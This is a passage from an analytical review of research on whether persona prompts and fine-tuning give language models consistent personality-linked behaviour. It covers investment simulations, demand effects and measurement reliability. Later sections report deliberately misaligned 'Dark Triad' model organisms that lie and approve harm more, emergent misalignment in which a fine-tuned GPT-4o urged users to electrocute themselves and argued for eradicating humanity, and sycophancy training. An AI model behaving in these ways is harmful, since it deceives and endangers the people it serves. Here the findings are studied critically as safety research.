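Borman and colleagues suggested that the simulation gave GPT-4 more information. Their appendices contain an example of each prompt, both about 360 words long. Roughly 40% of the survey prompt only explains which number stands for which answer, so the simulation prompt does have more text about the situation. The table compares the parts that could help a model apply the traits.

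| Cue | Survey prompt | Simulation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Levels of five traits | Levels of the same five traits |
| Use of the traits | Answer as a human with these characteristics would; think about which traits are most relevant | Make all actions fit the traits; consider each aspect of the personality |
| Learning style | Research alone or ask for help | Research alone or talk to an expert |
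| Impulsiveness | Snap decisions; reliance on instinct | No time limit; invest when satisfied with the research |
| Risk | Risk and profit in general | Return and chance of loss for each of five companies |
| Other values | Solar panels, solar water heating, wind turbines | One eco-conscious company, one with new technology |

The simulation has a clear advantage only for risk, where a choice between a 10% and a 50% chance of loss makes caution easy to express. For learning style, the two prompts offer almost the same choice, though the simulation includes a statement that both methods give the same information. Yet the number of traits with the expected effect also rose from three to five for learning style, which extra information can't easily explain.

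The simulation also repeated its prompt for up to 25 research steps. Each prompt included a running count of how often the persona had researched each company, but not which method it had used. The count suggests that each step was a fresh request, since a model that could see its earlier choices would hardly need one. If so, GPT-4 could not have produced a consistent learning style by repeating its previous choice of method. If the team instead kept every step in one conversation, the prompts would eventually have totalled more than 9,000 words, with only the research counts changing between them.

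Adding returns and risks to the survey would show whether information about the investments closes the gap, but the model might still need learned associations to use that information. In a stricter test, researchers would invent a trait, give it a meaningless name and define it in the prompt as a dread of losing money. Context alone would be enough to explain the results if a persona with this trait invested like a neurotic one and the bare word "neuroticism" had no effect. In the simulation, the bare trait labels did have effects, so context alone doesn't explain the results for at least some traits.

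### What the model fills in for itself

A short prompt leaves almost everything about a person open, and the model may fill the gaps differently for different personas. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) showed this problem by asking GPT-4o mini to act as a customer while they varied the prices of 40 supermarket products from zero to twice the normal price. When the price was higher, the model also assumed that the customer had paid more last time, that a competing product cost more, and that the product had longer until it expired.

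These assumptions are reasonable in a real shop, where prices tend to move together, but they spoil an experiment meant to change only one thing. As the price rose, demand fell among about 1,000 human respondents, while the model's simulated demand rose at first and then fell.

"Neuroticism: High" might similarly lead a model to imagine someone younger or poorer. An investor with few savings has good reason to choose the bond whatever their temperament, so personas could choose differently because the model assumed they had different savings. The model would still have learned an association in training, but it would be between neuroticism and money, and the caution would follow from ordinary reasoning. Researchers could test for this by giving every persona the same age, income and savings. If the difference then disappeared, the assumed circumstances would have caused it.

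This remedy can also distort the results. Gui and Toubia found that adding demographic details brought the demand curve closer to the human one without fully correcting it, and that mentioning a fact can make it affect the model's choices more than it would affect a real shopper's. Similarly, mentioning savings in a prompt may make them affect the model's answers more than they affect most investors' decisions.

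### Stated intentions and what models then do

A model's context can also include its own earlier answers. In their June 2026 study, Kocielnik and colleagues tested how much these answers explain the match between self-report and behaviour. They gave eleven models versions of the four tasks from *The Personality Illusion* (the card game, moral dilemmas, confidence ratings and stereotyping).

They compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. In this psychological theory, a person's intention to do a specific thing is the best guide to whether they will do it. People's stated intentions correlate with their behaviour at about 0.47. For the card game, one item was "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently", followed by the name of the game and the number of rounds. Other items asked whether the strategy seemed sensible, expected and achievable.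 Each model answered once about a cautious strategy and once about a gain-seeking one. The other tasks had similar pairs of opposing or alternative strategies.

In half the runs, the model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation. In the rest, it did the task in a new conversation with the same settings. The table gives the average correlations between its answers and how well its behaviour fitted the relevant strategy.

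| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence ratings | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Moral dilemmas | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Without the stereotyping task, the average within a conversation was 0.40, similar to the human figure. The best Big Five trait for each of the remaining three tasks reached only 0.06 or 0.07. Across conversations, the link between stated intentions and behaviour disappeared for the dilemmas but remained for confidence and stereotyping. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that self-reports predict behaviour across conversations only when something outside the prompt, such as training, determines the behaviour.

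The result for the dilemmas is strong evidence for the context explanation. The models never gave way to the user after questions about using independent judgement, but they did so in 43% of cases after questions about deferring to the user, and in 55% with no questions in the conversation. They largely followed the strategy they had just rated, although they had not been instructed to.

A much less specific questionnaire had a similar effect. When the models first filled in the BFI-44, which mentions neither dilemmas nor card games, they gave way in only 17% of cases. They also turned over an average of 13.2 cards, compared with 8.9 without the questionnaire. The questions, the answers or the extra text could be responsible. Giving a persona a personality test before a task in the same conversation may therefore change the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure.

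### Why the correlations need care

The comparison between the two kinds of questionnaire was unequal. The questions about intentions named a strategy that the experimenters changed between runs, while the Big Five questions stayed the same. A model's Big Five scores varied little between runs, with standard deviations of roughly 0.13 to 0.21 on a five-point scale, and a nearly constant score can't predict much. The researchers acknowledge that their design favours the specific questions, because they wanted to test specificity. They also rule out unreliable measurement as the cause when models play personas, because the Big Five scales were then about as internally consistent as in people.

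Consistent answers don't guarantee a link with behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces a questionnaire about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. All five of its scales had a reliability of at least 0.93, but there was still a gap between the models' self-reports and their behaviour.

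Much of the correlation between reported intentions and behaviour comes from a difference between strategies. In three of the four tasks, the results form two separate clusters, one for each strategy, and only the card game shows a clear relation within each cluster. The strategy named in the questions can therefore change both the rating and the behaviour, even if a model that reports a slightly stronger intention than usual behaves no differently.

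The negative correlation for stereotyping is especially easy to misread, because a model could produce it without changing its behaviour at all. Suppose a model's answers are always 90% stereotyped, so they fit the "fast intuitive" strategy at 0.9 and the "unbiased" strategy at 0.1. If the model rates its intention to be unbiased as 7 and its intention to be intuitive as 4, the stronger intention always goes with the worse fit, and the correlation is −1. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the result to what happens when people's efforts to suppress a bias backfire, but the correlation doesn't by itself show that models with stronger intentions to be unbiased produce more stereotypes.

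When the researchers compared changes in intention with changes in the raw amount of stereotyping, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.16. Stereotyping is stable across conversations, and self-report is too, to a lesser degree, but the two hardly agree. The confidence task is more likely to show real agreement, with a correlation of 0.53, though three models account for most of that and seven of the others had correlations of 0.15 or less.

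This study also can't show what assigned traits do, because its personas were mostly occupations and interests, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a hobbyist potter. Being a potter doesn't imply turning over any particular number of cards, so it isn't surprising that these personas didn't create a link between self-report and behaviour.

### Agreement or copying?

Even without a stable disposition, a model might stick to what it has already written. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model, and answered again. In some runs the model could see its first answer, and in others the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

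Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. What the model had learned about geography was the same in both conditions, so the visible answer alone made it more consistent. The model never changed a visible answer when the advice agreed with it or when there was no advice.

However, repeating an answer to the same question is easier than turning a rating into an action. If a model has written that it intends to avoid losses, that statement is practically an instruction for the card game. But if it has only given 5 to "worries a lot", copying that answer isn't enough, because the model still has to connect worrying with bonds.

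Researchers could separate the effect of the persona from that of the earlier answer by changing the answer. The prompt would describe a highly neurotic persona, but the conversation would show a rating of 1 on the worry item. If the model then invested like a calm person, the earlier answer would be the main influence on its choice. If it still preferred the bond, the persona description would matter more.

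### Instructions and labels

The instruction to make every action fit the traits probably made the persona effects in the investment simulation larger. The instruction doesn't explain the direction of those effects, because it is the same for every persona and doesn't specify which investment fits which trait. The GPT-4o agents in Newsham and Prince's study also changed their working day to suit their traits without that instruction. If the differences in the investment task disappeared when the instruction was removed, the model could still have learned the associations but need prompting to apply them.

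The wording of the persona is a bigger problem. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated classic psychology experiments with language models, adding a one-sentence persona to some of the prompts. The agreeable persona "values group harmony highly", while the disagreeable one is comfortable disagreeing. In one experiment, another participant asked for a costly favour. The agreeable persona always complied and the disagreeable one almost never did, whether or not the other participant had helped them first. Bose attributes such results to the particular sentence used, since the model may have followed it as an instruction.

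Borman and colleagues avoided this by giving only trait names and levels, but two of their companies had suggestive labels. A model can connect an agreeable persona with the "eco-conscious" company, or an open one with "new technology", because the words have similar associations. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) gives a reason to take such cues seriously. Models answered items about the same characteristic less consistently when researchers made it less obvious what the items measured.

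Researchers could test whether wording explains the results by writing a simple program that chooses the option whose wording is closest in meaning to the persona description, without any model of how people behave. If the program matched GPT-4's pattern of choices, wording would be enough to explain that pattern. Researchers could also describe Ruby by its products rather than its values, and move the labels to other companies. Labels can't explain everything in the original task, because Diamond, Platinum and Emerald had no labels and differed only in name, return and risk.

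The order of the companies can't by itself produce a difference between personas either, since all 243 were given the same list. But it could change the size of a difference, for example if one persona tended to choose the first acceptable option.

### Two options, a scale or a blank page

A forced choice can make a slight preference look like a strong one. Suppose a model gives the bond a probability of 55% for a neurotic persona and 45% for a calm one. If the researchers sample many answers, the neurotic persona will choose the bond about 10 percentage points more often. If they always take the most likely answer, the neurotic persona will choose the bond every time and the calm one never will, a difference of 100 points, even though the model's probabilities are the same. Asking the persona to divide $1,000 between the bond and the fund would let it express a mild preference.

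The format doesn't always matter this much. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) compared two formats with GPT-5.4 playing 50 characters in 500 situations. The model chose among three ways of handling emotions at work in one format and rated them on a scale in the other. The three strategies had largely the same relations with the Big Five traits in both formats. More conscientious characters were less likely to express their feelings genuinely, and this relation also appeared on the rating scale (r = −0.516), so the forced choice had not created it.

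But a rating scale still shows the model the possible behaviours. Free response is a harder test, because the model has to produce the behaviour without being shown it. Researchers might ask a model with a neurotic persona only what it plans to do with $1,000, then have raters who don't know the persona score the reply for caution. If trait effects were strong with fixed options and absent in free replies, the options probably supplied the connection between trait and behaviour. The researchers would also have to check that the raters could detect caution, because poor scoring would also make the effects seem absent in free replies.

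*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* reports a gap between models' questionnaire answers and the text they generate. Giving models personas that differed in demographic characteristics, such as age and gender, shifted their questionnaire answers in the expected directions. The probabilities of generated text also shifted, but not in ways that followed human patterns. Age and gender aren't personality traits, so this is only indirect evidence about how a model plays a neurotic investor.

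### Guessing what the experimenter expects

Human participants sometimes change their behaviour to fit what they think the researchers want. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and usually hide the purpose of an experiment to reduce it. This may not work with language models, because their training data may already include a description of the experiment and its result.

Bose tested this with Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. One version of the prompt named the experiment, and the other described an ordinary group task. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never conformed in the ordinary version but did so in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment, sometimes after stating the correct answer.

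Naming the experiment in the prompt had almost no effect on two Llama models without a persona. When the prompt also included the agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines, but in only 3.8% when Bose replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols. Its conformity therefore seems to reflect memory of one particular experiment. gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7% and 85.8% of the corresponding trials, so its response was much more general. The word "conformity" in the prompt may also have acted as an instruction.

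Models don't always reproduce a famous result. Bose found essentially no sunk-cost effect (the tendency to continue a bad project because of money already spent) in gpt-oss-120B, even when the prompt named the study.

The investment task was newly written, so GPT-4 could not have memorised its outcome, but a prompt that lists five trait levels and instructs the model to follow them makes the purpose fairly obvious. GPT-4 may have chosen what a psychologist would expect a neurotic investor to choose. To do that, it must have learned how people associate neuroticism with investing, which is close to the association explanation. Such a demand effect would therefore weaken the case that taking on the persona makes the model cautious, but not the case that the model has learned the stereotype.

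Researchers could test this by suggesting a false hypothesis in the prompt, for example that neurotic investors prefer the share fund. If the personas followed the suggestion, and the trait had no effect when the prompt suggested nothing, the experimenter's apparent expectation would be enough to explain the result.

Hiding the purpose of a study has a disadvantage with models, however. Gui and Toubia recommend describing the experimental design in the prompt to make clear which facts should stay constant, and this improved the simulated demand curves in every model they tried. Their approach makes sense for predicting human behaviour, but if the goal is to find out what a model does without being told what is under study, the description could create the effect. Running the test with and without the description would show how much it matters.

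### One question against ten decisions

The number of measurements could produce a gap between survey and simulation even if the model used exactly the same knowledge in both. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that would remain if random error were removed. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k equally good measurements:

Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁),

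where R₁ is the reliability of one.

Kocielnik and colleagues' data provide a realistic starting point. When models played personas, the eight neuroticism items of the BFI-44 had an average reliability of 0.83. Working backwards with the formula gives about 0.38 for a single item. Ten decisions of the same quality would then have a reliability of

10 × 0.38 / (1 + 9 × 0.38) ≈ 0.86.

If an assigned trait had a correlation of 0.20 with the behaviour in the absence of measurement error, the observed correlation would be 0.20 × √R, or about 0.12 with one survey question and 0.19 with ten decisions. With 243 personas, a correlation must exceed about 0.126 to be statistically significant. The correlation would therefore be significant slightly less than half the time with the survey question and about 83% of the time with the ten decisions. Since non-significant results counted as misses, more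 measurements alone could have raised the simulation's score.

The simulation had far more measurements of learning style than the survey, which may explain the improvement there. The number of measurements can't explain the improvement in appetite for risk, which the survey measured with two questions and the simulation with a single final investment. A more likely reason is that the simulation offered a more concrete choice.

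The formula also assumes that each measurement captures the same thing equally well and that the errors are independent. Repeated answers from one model often violate these assumptions. If the model always gives its most likely answer, repeating a prompt ten times produces ten identical replies, and the reliability stays at 0.38. Bose warns against treating the study's 41,904 model calls as independent samples.

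Wording causes a less obvious problem. Some personas may react to a particular phrase in a way that has nothing to do with the trait, and they will do so every time they see it. Suppose that 38% of the variation in a single answer comes from the trait, 42% from such reactions and 20% from random error. Averaging ten answers reduces only the random part, from 20 to 2, so the trait's share is

38 / (38 + 42 + 2) ≈ 46%,

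instead of the 86% that the formula promised. Bose cites an assessment of eleven cognitive biases in eight models in which differences in wording contributed more uncertainty than random variation did for most of the biases. Ten differently worded decisions are therefore worth much more than ten repetitions of one.

The investment task breaks the assumptions in two further ways. It keeps a running count of research, through which a chance early choice can affect later ones. The personas also decide when to stop, and the hasty neurotic ones stopped early, so the task measured their learning style less reliably than that of personas that kept going.

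A fair comparison would use equal numbers of survey questions and decisions, and vary the wording of both. If the simulation's advantage then disappeared, repeated measurement could explain the gap. It would not explain why the trait is related to behaviour at all, because averaging only makes an existing relation easier to see. If a trait had no effect on any single decision, the average of ten decisions would show no effect either.

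## Does training on questionnaire answers alone change behaviour?

Experiments with persona prompts can't rule out the context explanation, because the description is still in the conversation when the model acts. With fine-tuning, researchers can instead train a model on questionnaire items and the answers a certain kind of person would give, then test it on something else without describing a persona. If the item-mapping explanation is right, training on 36 new item-answer pairs should change those 36 answers and nothing else. If the model instead connects the answers with a kind of person, a shift towards that kind of person would produce all 36 answers and should also change the model's choices in other tasks.

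Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. In AI safety, a model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault to study it. The Dark Triad is a set of three antisocial traits: Machiavellianism (cynical and calculating manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and a need for admiration), and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness).

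### Fifty-six models and at most 140 answers

The training data came from questionnaires that psychologists use to measure these traits, with 36 items for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy. For OpenAI's models, the team had to drop 20 of the psychopathy items to comply with the company's usage rules. Each training example paired a question about how the model would respond to a statement with an extreme answer, such as "I would answer that I strongly agree with that statement." The team reworded items so that half of the answers in each set agreed with the statement and half disagreed.

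A fourth set combined the other three. The team also made a "light" version of each set by reversing every answer. They trained eight versions of each of seven models (four from OpenAI, two from Google, and Llama 3.3 70B), 56 in total. All seven models had already been trained as assistants.

The tests included two questionnaires, the SD-3 and a measure of empathy, and 20 moral dilemmas about whether to harm somebody. In ten of the dilemmas, the harm serves a greater good, so a rule against harming people conflicts with a judgement based on consequences. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so the rule and the consequences both count against it. The models also did a deception task, in which they had three chances to gain by lying to another player and three chances to help the other player by telling the truth.

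| Training | Harm approved, both theories reject it | Harm approved, theories conflict | Lies out of 3 | Helpful truths out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 | 2.41 |
| All three traits | 44.3% | 71.9% | 1.44 | 2.31 |
| Machiavellianism | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 | 2.23 |
| Narcissism | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| Psychopathy | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 | 2.02 |

The two kinds of dilemma make it possible to separate two reasons for rejecting harm. Suppose a model decides by consequences with probability U, and when it doesn't, rejects harm on principle with probability D. If R₁ is the share of harmful actions it rejects when the theories agree and R₂ the share when they conflict, then

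U = R₁ − R₂ and D = R₂ / (1 − U).

For the original models, the published averages give U = 0.777 − 0.504 ≈ 0.27 and D ≈ 0.69. For the models trained on all three traits, U is 0.28 and D is 0.39. By this measure, the training hardly changed how much weight the models gave to consequences (U), but it greatly weakened their objection to harm as such (D).

### New items with familiar meanings

The dark models also scored much higher on the SD-3, and the light ones scored lower. Lulla and colleagues treat this as evidence that the models hadn't simply memorised answers, because the SD-3 shares no items with the training data. But psychologists designed the SD-3 as a short substitute for longer questionnaires, including most of those used in the training. One SD-3 item is "I feel embarrassed if someone compliments me", and the training data included "When people compliment me I sometimes get embarrassed".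 A model that recognises the paraphrase can carry the answer over without having learned how narcissists behave.

This kind of recognition is easy. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, a small model that only compares the meanings of sentences matched 77% to 81% of established questionnaire items to the right characteristic. The earlier contamination tests suggest that large models may also have memorised the SD-3's scoring.

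The empathy results have the same weakness. Narcissism training raised the score for cognitive empathy, the ability to tell what others feel, from 3.62 to 4.16, while Machiavellianism training left it at 3.63. The team points out that narcissistic people in their human sample also rated themselves highly on this ability. However, the narcissism training had practically given the models this result, because one of its items was "People are sometimes hard to understand" and the training answer was "strongly disagree".

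The dilemmas and the deception task differ more from the training data, though to varying degrees. The Machiavellianism set trained models to disagree that "There is no excuse for lying to someone else" and to agree that incurably ill people should be able to choose a painless death. A model could tell a lie by applying the first opinion, or approve a death in a dilemma by applying the second.

Narcissism training is therefore the most informative case. The questionnaire's 40 items are mostly about leadership, attention, success and appearance. Two concern the power to manipulate people or make them believe things, which is close to lying, but none mentions injuring or killing anybody. Yet approval of harm rose by about 18 percentage points in both kinds of dilemma. Item-mapping doesn't readily explain this rise, but it could occur if the model associates vanity with a lack of concern for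 others.

### Three traits or one bad character?

All the dark versions scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait they had been trained on. The original models did too, so the changes in scores after training are more informative than the ranking alone.

| Training | Change in Machiavellianism | Change in narcissism | Change in psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
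| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |

Models trained on Machiavellianism gained more on psychopathy than models trained on psychopathy did. On average, training raised the score for the matching trait by 1.32 points and the scores for the other two traits by 1.16, so only 0.16 points of the increase were specific to the trait. Most of the effect looks like a shift towards a generally bad character, or towards endorsing nasty statements.

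Some overlap is realistic, since the three traits tend to occur together in people. Machiavellianism and psychopathy are more closely related to each other than to narcissism, and the models show a similar pattern. But an experiment on how traits relate to behaviour needs traits that have different effects, and in this one the traits mostly had the same effect.

### How closely did the models resemble people?

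For comparison, the team gave questionnaires and behavioural tasks to 318 people recruited online, 277 of whom had complete behavioural data. They used LASSO, a form of regression that discards predictors that add little, to find which results predicted each trait.

In people, approval of harm predicted Machiavellianism mainly when the moral theories conflicted (a coefficient of 0.13, compared with 0.01 when both rejected the harm). That fits the idea of a calculating person who will do harm for a purpose. Machiavellian training, however, raised models' approval more when both theories rejected the harm (31.7 points) than when they conflicted (21.6 points). By the calculation above, U fell from 0.27 to 0.17, so the models took less account of consequences than before, whereas a calculating person should take more.

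The human evidence on narcissism is too weak to support a comparison. Lulla and colleagues emphasise that lying predicted narcissism in people and that narcissism training produced the most lies. They measured how well the regression predicted the scores of participants it had not been fitted to, using

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

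For narcissism, R² was −0.09, which means that guessing the average would have worked better.

For psychopathy, R² was fairly high at 0.54, but the regression kept only the participants' self-reported emotional empathy, gender and age, and none of the behavioural tasks. This doesn't show that psychopathy is unrelated to behaviour, because the regression could have dropped a task that overlapped with empathy. In both the models and the people, darker traits broadly go with less empathy and more willingness to do harm. The evidence for more detailed similarities is much weaker.

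### Could the training simply have damaged the models?

Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that their models overfitted to the short training answers and became worse at following instructions. A model that no longer handles a task properly may answer partly at random. Random answers in the deception task would average 1.5 lies out of three, and the four dark versions averaged between 1.43 and 1.62. Harm in the clear-cut dilemmas also rose from 22.3% and helpful truths fell from 2.41, as they would if random answers were pushing them towards 50% and 1.5 respectively.

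Random answering can't explain the change in the dilemmas where the theories conflict. The original models approved harm in 49.6% of them, almost exactly the 50% that random answers would give, while the dark versions approved it in 67.5% to 71.9%. These dilemmas are therefore better evidence of a real change than the lies are. A greater tendency to say yes could still have contributed, because approving the action always meant approving harm. The balance between agreement and disagreement in the training data makes this less likely.

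Another problem is that the team instructed the models to generalise. To keep them from merely repeating their training answers, the team added a system prompt that described the model as a simulator of personality profiles and told it to "emulate behavioral patterns associated with specific traits", based on its earlier answers to psychological questionnaires. The team doesn't specify whether the prompt was also present during the tests, or whether the original models received it. If it was present during the tests, the experiment doesn't show that questionnaire answers alone change behaviour. It would still be evidence against item-mapping, because the prompt names no trait and describes no behaviour, so the model would have had to work out both from what it had learned.

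### The missing controls

The light models are a control for the dark ones, because they were trained on the same items, with equally extreme answers and the same amount of training. If the two groups behave differently, the content of the answers must be responsible. Light training reduced the overall SD-3 score to 1.89, from about 2.5 in the original models (the average of their three trait scores). But for the dilemmas and the deception task, the team gives the light models' results only in charts, and its main comparisons are between the dark models and the original ones. Those comparisons can't separate the effects of the answers from the effects of fine-tuning in general.

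Training on extreme answers unrelated to personality, such as strong opinions about tea or train timetables, would show how much of the change comes from the format. Training on random answers to the personality questionnaire would show whether its vocabulary matters. Researchers could also teach a model the original questionnaire answers as facts about somebody else, for example that a Machiavellian person would strongly agree that it is wise to flatter important people. The model would learn the scoring key without describing itself. If its choices stayed the same, knowing the answers would not be enough to change behaviour.

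The outcome measures were also narrow, since every test asked only for a rating from 1 to 5 or a choice between two options. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 small open models on the Big Five Inventory and the SD-3. In most models, changing the task instruction or the symbols for the answer options shifted the answers more than rewording the item or the persona did. Larger models may be steadier, but a result that depends on single ratings needs testing with several versions of the prompt.

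Lulla and colleagues left out the three interactive games that their human participants had played, two about risk and one about secretly seizing resources. They argue that the games depend on feedback over many turns, which a single question can't reproduce, and that they had predicted the traits poorly in people anyway. But models can play games that last many turns, as they did in the investment simulation and the card game in *The Personality Illusion*. None of the tests required a model to keep up a lie in conversation.

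### The same test with ordinary traits

No other team appears to have repeated this experiment, but an older experiment used the Big Five. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2-chat-7B on 4,318 answers to the Big Five Inventory that indicated high agreeableness and low neuroticism. The model's SD-3 scores fell from 3.31 to 2.16 for Machiavellianism, from 3.36 to 2.52 for narcissism and from 2.69 to 1.93 for psychopathy.

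Training on one questionnaire therefore changed the answers to another that measures different traits. However, the training examples included a written explanation of each answer, so the model learned from more than the items and answers alone. A general tendency to disagree could also have lowered the scores, since agreeing raises the dark-trait score on 22 of the SD-3's 27 items. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the training changed behaviour.

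Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, provide a more careful Big Five version. They left two small open models unchanged and trained add-on modules for them on real people's answers to 30 Big Five items. The modules received each person's five trait scores as numbers, so the prompt contained no description of a persona. The researchers then simulated a population and checked whether its answers to other items formed the same five groups as human answers do. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the strengths of item i's link to a trait in the human and simulated data, the similarity is

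φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²),

which is 1 when the two patterns are the same up to a scaling factor.

On 20 items outside the training set, φ averaged 0.85 for the Qwen model and 0.87 for the Llama model, compared with 0.99 between two halves of the human sample. On the BFI-2, which has different wording, it was about 0.80 for both. The researchers also replaced the Qwen model with a small network that received only the trait scores and a numerical summary of each item's meaning. With the same training, it scored only 0.40 on the 20 items and 0.28 on the BFI-2. Most of what carried over to new items must therefore have come from the language model's earlier training.

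The simulated people also answered questionnaires about grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, and their answers had roughly the right correlations with the Big Five. The researchers noted that this could be a halo effect, in which every desirable quality goes with every other. A crude prediction based on this assumption matched the published correlations almost as well as the Qwen model did (0.82 against 0.87).

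They therefore estimated the separate contribution of each trait. In all ten trained versions, conscientiousness was the best predictor of grit and extraversion the best predictor of leadership, a pattern that a halo alone would not produce. The expected trait was the best predictor of procrastination in only six versions and of self-esteem in only five. Some halo also remained, as openness had a correlation of 0.37 with grit in the simulated data but 0.08 in people.

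This result is much more specific than the general darkening in the Dark Triad experiment, but it covers only self-report. Nobody appears to have trained a model only on Big Five answers and then measured its behaviour.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) shows what such a test could look for, although its models were trained on a different kind of data, the reactions of an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. In the first four sets of models, those that had learned to believe they were worthless were 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than those that had learned to believe they had worth. For the other two pairs of opposing beliefs, the difference was only 3.9 to 7.9 points. Models that had learned to believe they were incapable answered "I don't know" more often. All the models still refused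 at least 94% of harmful requests, so the training had changed particular behaviours without making the models generally worse.

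## Does training on one kind of behaviour spread to others?

Lulla and colleagues trained models to answer questions about themselves and then tested how the models behaved. Researchers can also train a model to act a certain way in one area, without describing any character, and look for related behaviour elsewhere.

### From insecure code to talk of eradicating humanity

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for eradicating humanity.

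*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls from the original experiment. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material. The second control is more informative because its code was also insecure. The main difference was that a teacher who writes a security hole as an example is not being malicious or careless, unlike somebody who slips one into a stranger's program.

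Researchers have since produced the effect with bad advice on many subjects, and even with data whose individual examples look harmless, such as aesthetic preferences. Most measured it with a single score based on a few dozen questions or fewer. Domingues and colleagues instead tested eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, with 3,202 questions. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and left out test questions from the same field as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, which the Dark Triad experiment did not do. The control models showed almost no misalignment, so the effect came from the content of the answers and not from fine-tuning in general. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which of the eight behaviours had worsened.

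*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could make the same models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. The apparent change of character may therefore be partly a response to superficial features of the text.

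### How far does bad advice spread?

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured the spread more precisely. They fine-tuned two Qwen models and one each from the Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families, all with 7 to 14 billion weights. To create an unsafe persona, they trained each model on harmful answers about either medicine or extreme sports. In one example, a beginner asks which skateboarding trick to try first, and the answer recommends a big flight of stairs and no protective gear. They then tested the model on the subject it hadn't been trained on, and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social life. For a sycophantic persona, they trained on answers that agreed with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine, and tested on other subjects such as finance and sport.

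The team varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, so that some models learned the behaviour thoroughly and others hardly at all. Another model judged what share of the answers showed the persona. To compare the shares in two subjects, the team used the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. It converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The rates in the trained subject and a new one then lay close to a straight line:

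Φ⁻¹(rate in new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in trained subject).

The slope β measures how strongly the new subject follows the trained one. If the model had learned only the answers in its training data, β would be about zero.

Suppose that 216 of 256 medical answers are unsafe. Because the transform has no finite value at 0% or 100%, the team added half an answer to the count and a whole one to the total, which gives 216.5/257 ≈ 0.842 and a probit of about 1.00. With a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of −0.3 (invented, but the slope is realistic for medicine and DIY), the predicted probit for DIY is

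−0.3 + 0.6 × 1.00 = 0.3,

which corresponds to 62% unsafe answers. If a model had learned less, and only half of its medical answers were unsafe, the predicted rate for DIY would be 38%.

For each pair of subjects, the team fitted one line to all five models together. R² was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs in the main analysis. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, barely changed the slope, and neither did training only a small set of added weights. Most settings moved a model along the line, so they reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less.

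Predicting a new model's behaviour was harder. When the team fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe answers. R² was negative in seven of the 50 tests with unsafe answers. OLMo was one exception to the common pattern. After training on extreme sports, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

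### What the straight line can and can't explain

A simple theory would produce such lines. Suppose that training gives a model a single tendency of strength s, and that each subject d responds to it in its own way:

Φ⁻¹(rate in d) = a_d × s + b_d.

Eliminating s from the equations for two subjects gives a straight line with slope a_new / a_trained. On this theory, one underlying quantity determines how a model behaves in both subjects, which would fit the association explanation if that quantity were a trait.

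But Mukherjee and colleagues also found approximate lines when they trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, so the quantity needn't be a trait. They borrowed the method from research on classification, where models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data also follows a line after the probit transform.

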